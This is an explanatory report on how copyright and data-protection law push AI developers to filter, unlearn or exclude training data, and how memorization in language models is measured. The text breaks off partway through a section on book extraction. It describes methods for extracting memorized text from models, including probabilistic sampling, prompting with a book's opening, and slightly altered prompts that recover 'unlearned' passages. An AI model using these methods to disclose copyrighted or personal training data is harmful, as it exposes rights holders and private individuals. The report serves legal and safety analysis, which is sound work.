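# Legal pressure on AI training data: what models are made to suppress, and what that does for safety

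## What training data leaves in a model, and where developers can intervene

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on very large collections of text. These include copyrighted novels, personal details of people who never agreed to their use, and scientific papers containing hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. Rights holders, data-protection authorities and legislators therefore press developers to block certain outputs, alter models they have already trained, or leave material out of training altogether. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that more than a hundred copyright suits over generative AI are pending. Developers also choose to use the same methods to keep hazardous knowledge from users.

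Suppose a publisher writes to one such developer to complain about its chatbot. The publisher's staff asked the chatbot to continue a well-known novel from the opening line, and it produced page after page of the book. Such a complaint is realistic. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that two of the four commercial chatbots tested continued a protected novel at length when simply asked to. In the same week, the developer's safety team asks for a model that is less helpful to anyone working with dangerous pathogens. The two requests call for different work, though a manager could easily treat both as making the model forget and give them to one engineer. The reasons begin with how text gets into a model.

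### How text becomes weights

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which determine what it does. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program goes through the collected text and slightly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or fragment of a word). To produce text, the model predicts one token at a time, and a separate rule either always picks the most probable token or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples so that it answers questions and follows instructions.

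Most of what a model learns in pretraining is general, such as grammar, common facts, and that a dog is more likely to bark at a cat than at a chair. Researchers call this generalization, because the patterns also apply to text outside the training data. Memorization means that the weights encode specific training text, so the model can reproduce it exactly or almost exactly. Extraction means getting the model to output that text. Cooper and Grimmelmann write in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) that the probability of a near-exact copy has to be high enough to rule out coincidence. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each of fifty tokens a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce the passage about 60% of the time. At 0.5 per token, the chance is less than one in a thousand trillion.

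The same model can reproduce one book from its training data almost word for word and fail to reproduce another. Lemley and Cooper report that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, given a short snippet of the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book, a 99.2% match with the reference text. Meta had also trained the model on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, but the same procedure yielded only invented prose. That prose included the hero's name, James Stark, which was not in the prompt, so the weights held something about the novel, though the procedure found no sign that they held its text. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that the amount of memorized text varied enormously across 200 books and a range of downloadable models. Repetition in the training data and larger model size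 both increase memorization, as Carlini (2025) explains in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, and fine-tuning a model into a chatbot does not remove it.

Developers usually cannot say where in a model's weights a given piece of information sits, so they cannot delete a novel the way they would delete a customer's row from a database. Researchers writing for the Stanford AI Lab took the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, which most models of about seven billion weights complete with "thank you very much", and swapped out parts of the model's internal state to see which ones the completion relied on. The word "thank" depended on the name "Dursley" in the prompt, through fairly abstract features such as a connection with the Harry Potter characters, while "much" depended only on the "thank" and "very" just before it. The model still completed the sentence when the researchers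 changed the family's name to Weasley. Removing that sentence from the model would also damage its ordinary command of English phrases.

The Stanford group also found a case where deleting a sequence from the training data would not have stopped a model from producing it. Pythia 6.9B, a small research model, completed a list of medical abbreviations with a sequence that occurs exactly once in its training data. This looks like memorization, but a version of the model saved before training reached the sequence produced it too.

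### Five points of intervention

A developer can act at five points. They follow the order in which a model comes into being.

1. Choice of data. Before training starts, the text is still a set of files, and an engineer can search it and delete from it much as from a database. This is data exclusion. It can help reduce copyright and privacy violations and take out examples that contain dangerous knowledge, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It does nothing for models already in service, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that experiments with pretraining data can be expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

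2. Training itself. A developer can change the procedure so that single documents leave a fainter mark. Differential privacy, for instance, puts a mathematical limit on how much any one example can alter the finished model. Other schemes organize training so that engineers can later redo only part of it when someone asks for a deletion. The developer has to choose such a scheme in advance, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*: nobody can add it to a model that already exists.

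3. Changes to the weights after training. Unlearning methods adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material. The engineer supplies a forget set, the data to erase, and usually a retain set, the data on which performance should stay the same. The change travels with the weights, which matters if the developer publishes them. For current language models, these methods come with no assurance that the influence of the forget set is gone.

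4. Refusal training. This is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline certain requests, and it can aim at targets that no list of documents would capture. ChatGPT's conduct in July 2026 gives an idea of the reach of refusals, whatever mechanism OpenAI used. In the middle of the month it declined to imitate living authors but still obliged for dead ones; by 27 July, The Next Web (2026) reported, it was turning down requests for Dickens and Hemingway as well. Any text of theirs that the weights hold stays where it was.

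5. Output filter. This is software outside the model that checks a response and blocks or changes it before the user sees it. A developer can install or revise one without any retraining. It never touches the weights, and people who download an open-weight model run that model without the filter.

Lawyers and safety staff ask for the same interventions from this list. According to COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to safeguards against infringing outputs, but its drafters dropped an earlier measure aimed at memorization in the model itself. The code's safety chapter also calls for filtering and refusal training, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

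### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues, a group of more than thirty computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, sort these methods by aim. Removal makes the model's weights independent of particular training data, as if the model had never been trained on it. Suppression makes targeted content less likely to appear in outputs, even if the weights still hold it.

The simplest way to remove data's influence from a model is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers often call this the gold standard and judge cheaper methods against the resulting model, known as a retrained reference. Retraining today's large models is often too expensive. Research on unlearning developed largely as a search for cheaper methods after the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, which included a right for individuals to have their data erased. The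 early methods dealt mainly with classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of categories. Most of what is now called unlearning for chatbots aims at suppression instead of removal. Bogen and colleagues remark that it arguably has nothing to do with unlearning and looks more like the ordinary training that shapes a model's behavior.

Problems arise when a developer is ordered to remove material and only suppresses it, or the reverse. If a regulator requires a developer to delete one person's records from a model's training data, a filter on the person's name does not satisfy the order, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Suppressed material can also come back. When Stanford AI Lab researchers tried three unlearning methods on 90 memorized passages, slightly altered prompts extracted 10 to 15 more tokens of the original from models that had supposedly lost it. Evaluators therefore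 use relearning tests, in which they briefly fine-tune an unlearned model to see how quickly the erased material returns. But suppression may be enough if the regulator cares only about what users see.

Removing material from the training data does not guarantee that a model won't output it or something close to it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number. A developer deletes every document that contains it and retrains, but the new model has still processed many other phone numbers and may produce the deleted one. This alone is not very alarming, since a model that produces the number by chance has no more information about its owner than a random dialer has. Their Spiderman example is more serious. A developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman it could identify and retrain an image generator from scratch. Photographs of people in Halloween costumes would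 remain, and from those the model could still produce a picture close enough to infringe. Similarly, the makers of CommonCanvas, an image model, used only pictures under Creative Commons licenses, but the model can draw Mickey Mouse because the collection included people's own photographs from places like Disney World.

Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colors red and blue and the human figure from the training data might well remove Spiderman, but it would also remove a large part of what made the model useful. Somebody has to draw the line between costume photographs and comic books, and no technical fact settles where it goes. Two engineers who choose different forget sets for "Spiderman" will therefore retrain two different reference models, and an unlearning method may look successful against one and poor against the other.

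A model's outputs also do not reliably show what its weights contain. Evaluators mostly test unlearning methods by prompting the model, since they cannot read the weights. But a model can produce information that its weights do not contain, because users supply information in their prompts. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one patient's records but keeps those of many similar people. If a user types in the patient's age and address, the model may still correctly guess the patient's health from what it learned about the others. A commercial chatbot may also withhold text that the underlying model has memorized. So removal may have worked even if the information appears in the outputs, and its absence is only weak evidence of success.

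Bogen and colleagues add two mismatches. Controlling a model's outputs does not give developers control over how people use them. For example, a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule may need only one innocuous detail about a chemical reaction to make it. Removal and suppression also both tend to affect material that developers did not mean to change.

These arguments are based on how the technology works and illustrated with examples. They show what no one can guarantee, but they give little evidence of how often a given method fails. A filter that stops 99 out of 100 recitations of training text doesn't provide a guarantee, but it might still satisfy a court. Bogen and colleagues themselves expect judges and regulators to look for reasonable efforts, not perfect results.

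### Expression, personal data and capability

Copyright protects a work's expression, meaning its particular words or images, but leaves its facts and ideas free for anyone to use. The publisher in the opening example can object when a chatbot recites the novel, but has much less ground to object when it gives the hero's name. Cases in between are hard to judge because courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar", and no formula captures that test. A German and an English court have also disagreed on whether memorized text in the weights is itself a copy. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) sets out the view of some legal scholars that the technical fact of copying is the wrong thing to look at, since machine learning often makes no use of a work's expression as such. Developers may also block more than copyright covers. For example, refusing to imitate Dickens's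 style protects nobody's rights in his novels, which have been out of copyright for generations.

Data protection covers information about a person, whatever form it takes. A phone number is the same personal data in an email, a table or a paraphrase, so a filter that looks for copied sentences will miss most of the ways a model could disclose it. Data protection can also cover information that was not in the training data. California's privacy regulators, for example, count inferences about a consumer as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile. Because copyright and data protection cover different things, evidence about one is of limited use for the other. Carlini, who led much of the early work on extraction, looked for email addresses and medical details, as an attacker would, and warns lawyers against reading his figures as rates of copyright infringement. Most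 of what he and his colleagues extracted from ChatGPT was boilerplate that appears all over the internet.

Safety teams worry about the facts and skills a model learns. The wording of the training text does not matter for this purpose, and often no single document does either. A few items, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, are dangerous in themselves, and a developer can search for and remove them. Much of the rest can be derived from harmless material. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and few people would want a model without high-school chemistry. They concluded that the boundaries for removal were unclear. Later evidence is more favorable to excluding data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites emerging research in which careful engineering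 of the pretraining data built strong safeguards against harmful capabilities. Exclusion presumably works best on specialized material that a model could not easily piece together from textbooks, while the chemistry objection still applies to everything else.

The developer that received the two requests could stop most of the recitals with a filter that compares each response with the text of the novel, though it would have to keep a copy of the novel, or something derived from it. The same filter would let through answers about pathogens, because a useful answer need not match any document. Leaving virology papers out of the next model's training data might help the safety team, but it would not stop the model from reciting the novel.

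## Working out whether the law targets outputs, weights or data

The developer's filter would settle the publisher's complaint if it concerned only what the chatbot shows users. But the publisher could also argue that the model itself contains the novel, or that the developer took the novel from a pirate site. These are separate legal claims, and a developer can resolve one without resolving the others. Before choosing a fix, the developer has to work out whether the demand concerns outputs, weights or data. Data-protection law can apply to all three, and its regulators do not simply follow the copyright courts.

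### Outputs: what users can get from the chatbot

American copyright cases over AI depend mostly on fair use, a defense that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh factors including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. In June 2025, two federal judges in California accepted this defense for training language models. Both relied partly on the fact that users could not read the plaintiffs' books through the model.

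In Bartz v. Anthropic, a group of authors sued the maker of Claude. Judge William Alsup assumed, as the authors contended, that the trained models' weights retained compressed copies of their books, but he still ruled for Anthropic on training. Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to block infringing text, and the authors did not allege that any had reached users. Alsup remarked that they would have had a different case if it had.

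In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria relied on tests in which Meta's Llama models produced no more than fifty words of any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to draw out training text. The lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey, wrote *Sandman Slim*, for which Lemley and Cooper's experiments produced only invented prose. J. K. Rowling was not a plaintiff. A developer should be careful about relying on the ruling for a book that its model can reproduce from beginning to end, because the judge had no such book before him.

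Courts elsewhere are still considering claims about outputs. Lemley and Cooper list two 2025 decisions from New York, one in the *New York Times*'s suit against Microsoft and OpenAI and the other in a group of suits against OpenAI. In each, the judge declined to dismiss claims that some outputs were substantially similar to the plaintiffs' works, which means only that the plaintiffs may try to prove them. A California judge had earlier dismissed a much broader theory, in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, that every output of a model trained on a book infringes the copyright in that book. But the writers suing in New York complained of plot summaries as well as word-for-word copying, including ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones*. A filter that looks for matching sentences would let such a summary through. If courts find that summaries infringe, the developer will need something closer to refusal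 training, which will probably block a good deal of lawful discussion of books.

The leading European case concerns text that may never have been in the model's weights. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news sites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and a Budapest court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Gemini can fetch web pages when asked a question and build its answer from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court, gave an opinion on how the judges should answer the referred questions. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the opinion does not bind the judges, who were only then starting to deliberate.

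Like Company relies on a special right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications. Szpunar holds that this right covers an article's form of expression but not its facts. In his view, a chatbot can infringe the publisher's reproduction right by obtaining the article unlawfully, for instance by circumventing a paywall, or by reusing its wording so recognizably and fully that the reader no longer needs the original. If answers systematically reuse wording in this way, the provider also infringes the publisher's right to make the article available to the public.

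*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the publisher's own example probably fails this test. A user asked Gemini to summarize an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini described a special pool and its dimensions and reported public criticism of the plan, none of which was in the article. An answer can therefore be badly wrong without infringing the publisher's right, though a false statement about the singer might well breach data-protection law.

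Szpunar's remarks on responsibility may matter most to developers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he would hold the provider liable where the infringing use is inherent in its business model, or where it has not taken adequate measures to counter such use credibly and effectively. This gives providers a strong reason to install safeguards on what the chatbot fetches and what it prints. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, points out that Szpunar does not say which measures are adequate, and suggests instructing the model not to quote, limiting the length of borrowed passages, and comparing each answer with the original. Unlearning would not help here, because a model that had forgotten the article could still fetch it from the publisher's site.

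The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also focuses on outputs. Signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against infringing outputs. They also commit to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service or, for open-source models, to alert users to the prohibition in the documentation. Both commitments apply whether the signatory uses the model in its own product or supplies it to another company. A signatory can meet them without checking what its model's weights contain.

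### Weights: whether the model is itself a copy

Rights holders have good reason to target a model's weights as well as its outputs. TechnoLlama's blog post on the litigation, *Persistence of memorization*, explains that if training turns out to be lawful, their next best argument is that the trained model is an infringing copy. If courts accepted that argument, every release of the model would also infringe, whatever its users did with it.

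The Munich Regional Court has accepted this argument twice, in suits brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. In November 2025 the court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics to nine songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI has appealed. In July 2026 the court ruled against Suno, an American company whose model generates music, over six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists four infringements: copying the songs for training in the United States, copying them through memorization in the model, communicating them to the public by offering the model, and reproducing and communicating them in outputs. The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail and still counts as a copy. When The Freelance published its report in early September,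 Suno could still appeal.

The Suno ruling also goes further than the OpenAI one. According to Conventus Law, the judges had described OpenAI's model as taking over the lyrics "completely", but for Suno they did not require an exact copy, because audio models discard detail by design. Instead, they considered which parts of a song the model had kept. Suno objected that its model was too small to store its training data, and the judges replied that GEMA had claimed only six songs. GEMA's prompts gave only the lyrics, style and title, so a recognizable melody in the output could not have come from the user. This is a sensible way to avoid mistaking information supplied in a prompt for something the model memorized.

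The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in November 2025, in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. It held that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. Getty had also brought a claim about outputs, but dropped it during the trial after Stability blocked the prompts in question. That simple fix did not end the dispute over the weights.

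The two courts differ partly because they had different evidence. Lemley and Cooper note that the London case concerned another model, images instead of text, and a different set of exhibits. GEMA could show the Munich judges particular songs coming out of particular models, while Getty's case on the weights was much more about how such models work in general. But the courts also disagree on principle. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual-property blog IPKat, objects that the Munich court treated statistical relationships as if they were fixed copies, and so blurred the line between a work and the auxiliary material from which someone might produce it. Lemley and Cooper reply to arguments of this kind that extraction would be impossible unless the weights encoded the text. They seem right on the technical point, but they are much less sure whether such an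 encoding is legally a "copy".

American courts have not yet decided when a model contains a copy of a work it was trained on. They have mostly rejected the cruder argument that a model infringes merely because its developer trained it on protected works. Lemley and Cooper expect them to adopt a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work if and only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*, because tens of thousands of attempts to extract *Sandman Slim* produced no significant part of the book.

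The hard cases are works that appear only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. Suppose a prompt yields a page of a novel once in a thousand tries. Nobody would say the model already contained the other 999 answers, so it seems odd to say it contained the one that matches. But the match is no accident. Lemley and Cooper's earlier research measured the chances of a model producing passages it could not have trained on, such as pages from later books in the same series, and the highest was about one in ten thousand trillion. They tentatively conclude that the model does not contain a copy in these cases, since a set of ingredients is not the finished dish. The article discloses that Lemley once represented both Meta and Anthropic in the cases above. Its conclusion hardly favors either company, though, since it implies that at least one of Meta's models contains infringing copies unless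 a defense applies.

The functional test is awkward to comply with because extraction methods keep improving. A model that contains no copy today may contain one next year, even if its weights have not changed. A developer also benefits under the test from making extraction difficult, even without removing anything, so an ordinary output filter might help. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court could treat a copy that users cannot practically reach as *de minimis*, too trivial to infringe. They concede that this would extend current law, and they cite an empirical study in which the *de minimis* defense usually failed. A court might also excuse the copy in the weights as fair use, for much the same reasons as training.

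*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) will probably not settle the matter for Europe. Szpunar discusses the trained model when he considers the acts of reproduction involved in training. But he regards the questions about training as hypothetical and advises the Court not to answer them, partly because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He adds that his views on such matters are sometimes only provisional. He does say that EU law generally permits training on protected works under an exception for text and data mining. In the OpenAI case, the Munich judges held that this exception does not cover lyrics that remain in the finished model. If the Court follows Szpunar's advice, it will not resolve that disagreement in this case.

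This matters because courts can order more than damages. American law allows a judge to order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. Lemley and Cooper think there are good fairness arguments against such an order, and the Munich court does not seem to have ordered anything close to it. The Freelance reports that the judges told Suno to stop making the songs available and to disclose its revenues, while The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* describes a ban on outputs that closely imitate the six songs. A developer can presumably do much of what such a ban requires with a filter, even though the court's finding was about the weights.

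If the model is a copy, every download makes another one. A developer who publishes a model's weights may therefore owe more than a company that keeps an identical model on its own servers. The developer also cannot rely on a filter, because downloaders can leave it out. Lemley and Cooper find this hard to defend as policy, though they think it follows from the statute.

A developer cannot realistically clear a whole model in advance. Cooper and colleagues used over a year of GPU time to test about 0.1% of the books in a single training collection. In practice, the developer will act on the works that someone complains about. It can try to change the weights, buy a license, or withdraw the model from the country concerned.

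### Data: how the developer got the material

Alsup's ruling in Bartz also addressed how Anthropic acquired its books. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, and had also bought printed books, cut them up and scanned them. Alsup held that fair use covered the scanning but not building a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic settled in 2025 for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement did not require Anthropic to destroy or retrain any model, and it did not release claims over outputs.

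The lesson for a developer is to pay for its books, but paying doesn't change what the model learns. A model trained on a scan of a purchased novel will memorize as much of it as a model trained on a pirated file with the same text, and the same is true of a chemistry textbook. So a legal claim about the source of the data can be extremely expensive and still leave all of the model's capabilities in place.

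Thomson Reuters v. Ross is a harder case for developers because no filter would have answered the claim. Ross copied headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service, to train a rival legal research tool. The tool pointed users to court decisions and did not print the headnotes. The trial judge still rejected fair use in February 2025, mainly because Ross was developing a substitute for Westlaw, as Lemley and Cooper explain. Both the trial judge and the Third Circuit, the appeals court that ruled in 2026, stated that the case was not about generative AI, so it is a poor guide to how a court would treat a chatbot. It does illustrate a claim that a developer could avoid only by licensing the data or leaving it out.

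Chhabria raised a related possibility in Kadrey, that a model might flood the market with new books that compete with the plaintiffs' books without copying them. He thought this harm could often defeat fair use if plaintiffs proved it, but the plaintiffs in Kadrey had not. Lemley and Cooper think the theory contradicts existing case law. If it succeeded, a filter against reproduction would be useless, because the competing books would contain no copied text for it to match.

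EU law covers training data through its text-and-data-mining exception, which lets developers run automated analysis on works they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has opted out. Cornelißen reports that, in Szpunar's reading, lawful access means developers may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or bypass technical protection. An opt-out for online material must be machine-readable. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that automated visitors should not access, and Google-Extended, Google's separate opt-out signal. Even a sentence in a site's terms of use may be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

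An engineer can comply with fairly little effort by checking these signals before each crawl. But an opt-out comes too late for models that already exist, and copies of the same article may remain on other sites that have not opted out. An opt-out may also not cover retrieval. Cornelißen notes that a common robots.txt signal, which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft plan to respect, covers training but not the live fetching at issue in Like Company's case. Szpunar suggests that rights holders check whether a developer has respected an opt-out by using the summary of training data that the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish.

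### Personal data: what counts as erasure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and, in certain circumstances, to erase it on request. Both duties suit customer databases but are hard to apply to language models, and European authorities disagree about whether they apply to the weights at all.

Hamburg's data-protection authority sided with developers in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that a language model stores fragments of words and mathematical relationships between them, which do not contain personal data. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, so nobody can demand erasure from the weights, but people keep their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs. It also argued that unlawful training would not make later use of the model unlawful. A developer in Hamburg could therefore answer an erasure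 request by cleaning up its stored files and filtering its outputs.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, did not accept this as a general rule. In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, it said that authorities must judge each model separately. A developer may call a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from the weights, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant for everyone whose data was used in training. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use. This resembles Lemley and Cooper's functional test but is much stricter. Under their test, a passage that a model produces once in a thousand attempts might not count as a copy, but it would be hard to call the risk insignificant if the model revealed a patient's diagnosis that often.

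The Board also discussed what follows if a developer trained on personal data unlawfully. An authority can fine the developer, restrict the use of the model, or order the developer to erase part of the training data. If lesser measures would not be enough, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, as long as this is proportionate. But if the developer has since made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the earlier breach should not affect it. This unusual incentive rewards developers for actually removing data from the weights, and it makes evidence of successful removal worth a lot of money. The opinion guides national authorities but does not bind courts.

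Regulators have been willing to accept less than retraining. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, told developers in 2025 that they should retrain a model in response to a justified request unless this is disproportionate, in which case effective and robust output filters may be enough. It recommended filtering with general rules that detect personal data rather than a blacklist of people who have complained. That makes sense, because a blacklist also blocks everyone who shares a name with a complainant and doesn't protect people who have never heard of the procedure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar approach in an amendment on sensitive data, such as health information, that remains in an AI system. If removing the data would take disproportionate effort, the developer could leave it there but would have to keep it from producing outputs or reaching third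 parties.

Accuracy is harder still. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking other information about the person as well. A 2025 noyb complaint concerned a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of murdering two of his children. Presumably no document in the training data contained this claim, so there would be nothing to delete, and a model retrained without every page that mentions the man could still invent a crime for him. Regulators who want to prevent such statements have to look at the chatbot's outputs, whatever they think about the weights.

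### From legal theory to fix

The table below gives the cheapest fix that could plausibly satisfy each legal theory. Where the law is unsettled, the fix is based on a judgment about where the law seems to be heading. A developer facing a claim would need legal advice for the relevant country.

| Legal theory | Cheapest compliant fix | Behavior suppressed | What stays in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
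| The chatbot's outputs copy a protected work | Output filter for close matches, with refusals if summaries also infringe | Reciting the work or retelling it closely | Any text the model has memorized |
| The chatbot fetches and retells news articles | Respect for paywalls and blocks; answers that give the facts in new words | Answers that replace the article | Everything, since the text comes from the website |
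| The model is itself a copy | A license, or unlearning of the works in dispute | With a license, none; with unlearning, recitals of those works | With a license, everything; with unlearning, facts, style and perhaps traces of the text |
| The developer used pirated files | Purchase or license of the works; deletion of the files | None | Everything |
| The developer ignored an opt-out | Exclusion of the reserved pages from the next crawl | None in existing models | Everything in existing models; text from copies elsewhere in new ones |
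| Erasure of personal data under the GDPR | Deletion from stored files, plus a robust filter where the authority accepts one | Statements that disclose the person's data | Possibly the data itself |
| Inaccurate personal data under the GDPR | A filter or refusal for the disputed statement | The false statement, and often true ones about the same person | Whatever led the model to produce it |

Only the theory that the model is a copy and the strict reading of the GDPR give a developer much reason to spend money on changing weights. That spending might also help safety teams, because a method that reliably removed a novel or a patient's record would at least be worth trying on hazardous knowledge. The other theories mostly give developers reason to add filters, buy data and crawl the web more carefully.

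In California, the pages the publisher's staff got from the chatbot would support a claim about outputs, and a good filter might stop further infringement. In Munich, the same pages would also be evidence that the model contains the novel, and the developer would have to find out how much of the novel it contains.

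## Measuring what a model has memorized

The developer has the model's weights, so it can calculate how likely the model is to produce any given page of the novel, while the publisher can only type prompts and read the output. Both have to decide what result counts as memorization, because any competent model will match a few words of a novel by chance, even if the novel was not in its training data.

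### How long a match has to be

The usual test gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the other 50 (about 37 words). Researchers settled on this minimum because shorter matches are often coincidences. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could turn up in almost any novel. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticizes a study of fine-tuned models for counting matches of only five words in its headline figure of up to 85–90% of a book.

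Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how much the length of the reproduced text matters. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended. Given the preceding text, the model produced the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was the model predicting ordinary English. For 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only new passage behind that 0.04% had in fact been in the training data.

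A prompt can also give the answer away. A chatbot will repeat a sentence on request whether or not it was trained on it, so the repetition doesn't show that it memorized the sentence. Some more sophisticated methods have the same flaw. One searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen quotation, and it works on Llama 2 13B for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about missing every shot you don't take. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that it works equally well for a remark Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended.

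Their remedy is to run the same test on comparable text that cannot have been in the model's training data, and to count a passage as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than it gives the comparison text. For a novel, the comparison could be a later book by the same author, though someone has to check it for quotations first. The book they compared with *The Hunger Games* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had already memorized. The comparison text also has to be about as predictable as the text under test. The list of medical abbreviations that Pythia could complete before training on it might well look memorized next to ordinary prose.

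Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues call a passage extractably memorized if it passes this comparison and the model would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of tries. Calculating that number takes simple probability.

### How many tries it takes

Suppose the model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.95. The chance of producing the whole passage in one try, p, is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077. The chance of never producing it in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of producing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This reaches 90% after 29 tries.

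If the probability of each token is only slightly lower, at 0.90, p falls to about 0.005, and it takes 446 tries. An evaluator who sampled one response per passage would miss the 0.95 passage 92% of the time and the 0.90 passage more than 99% of the time, and might well report that the model had memorized neither.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure because researchers and developers mostly judged each passage by a single response, in which the model always picks the most probable token. That method would catch both passages above, since a token with a probability of 0.90 is always the most probable one. But it can miss a memorized passage if even one token is the model's second choice. In one of the paper's examples, Pythia 12B got 36 tokens right, chose a different token for the thirty-seventh,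 and then diverged from the original. When it instead drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the full passage.

An evaluator who has the weights can calculate how likely the model is to produce a passage without having to sample responses. They run the passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. Hayes and colleagues checked this method on 250 passages by generating 1,000 responses to each, and the results agreed.

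The level of p that should worry the developer depends on the passage, who might want it, and how many people use the model. Someone looking for a credit card number can try hundreds of times and check each answer elsewhere. If a million users each entered the opening of a passage with a p of 0.001, about a thousand of them would get the rest of it.

At the other extreme, a model can memorize a passage and almost never output it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later Dan Brown book as the comparison. Only 12.3% of the book could be extracted word for word within 100,000 tries per passage. Extracting the least probable of the memorized passages could take several times the age of the universe at a thousand tries a second. A developer could honestly report either percentage, but the lower one is closer to the test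 that Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to use when deciding whether a model contains a copy.

Exact matching also misses copies with small differences. Llama's version of *Harry Potter* sometimes has "Mom" where the reference text has "Mum", and one such change makes a passage fail an exact test. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that allowing for slight changes raised the share of extractable Wikipedia sequences in OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. In some cases the chance of extraction went from zero to over 85%. Near-exact matching suits the publisher's complaint better, since changing a few words does not make a copied page lawful.

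### Books in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of individual books. The researchers tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Half of the 200 were a random sample. The researchers chose the rest, including popular books, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta.

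The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated its chance of producing the next 50 exactly, counting anything above 0.1% as extraction. They then measured how much of the book fell within at least one extracted passage. As a check, they ran the same test on books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training had ended, and extracted only copyright notices and popular quotations.

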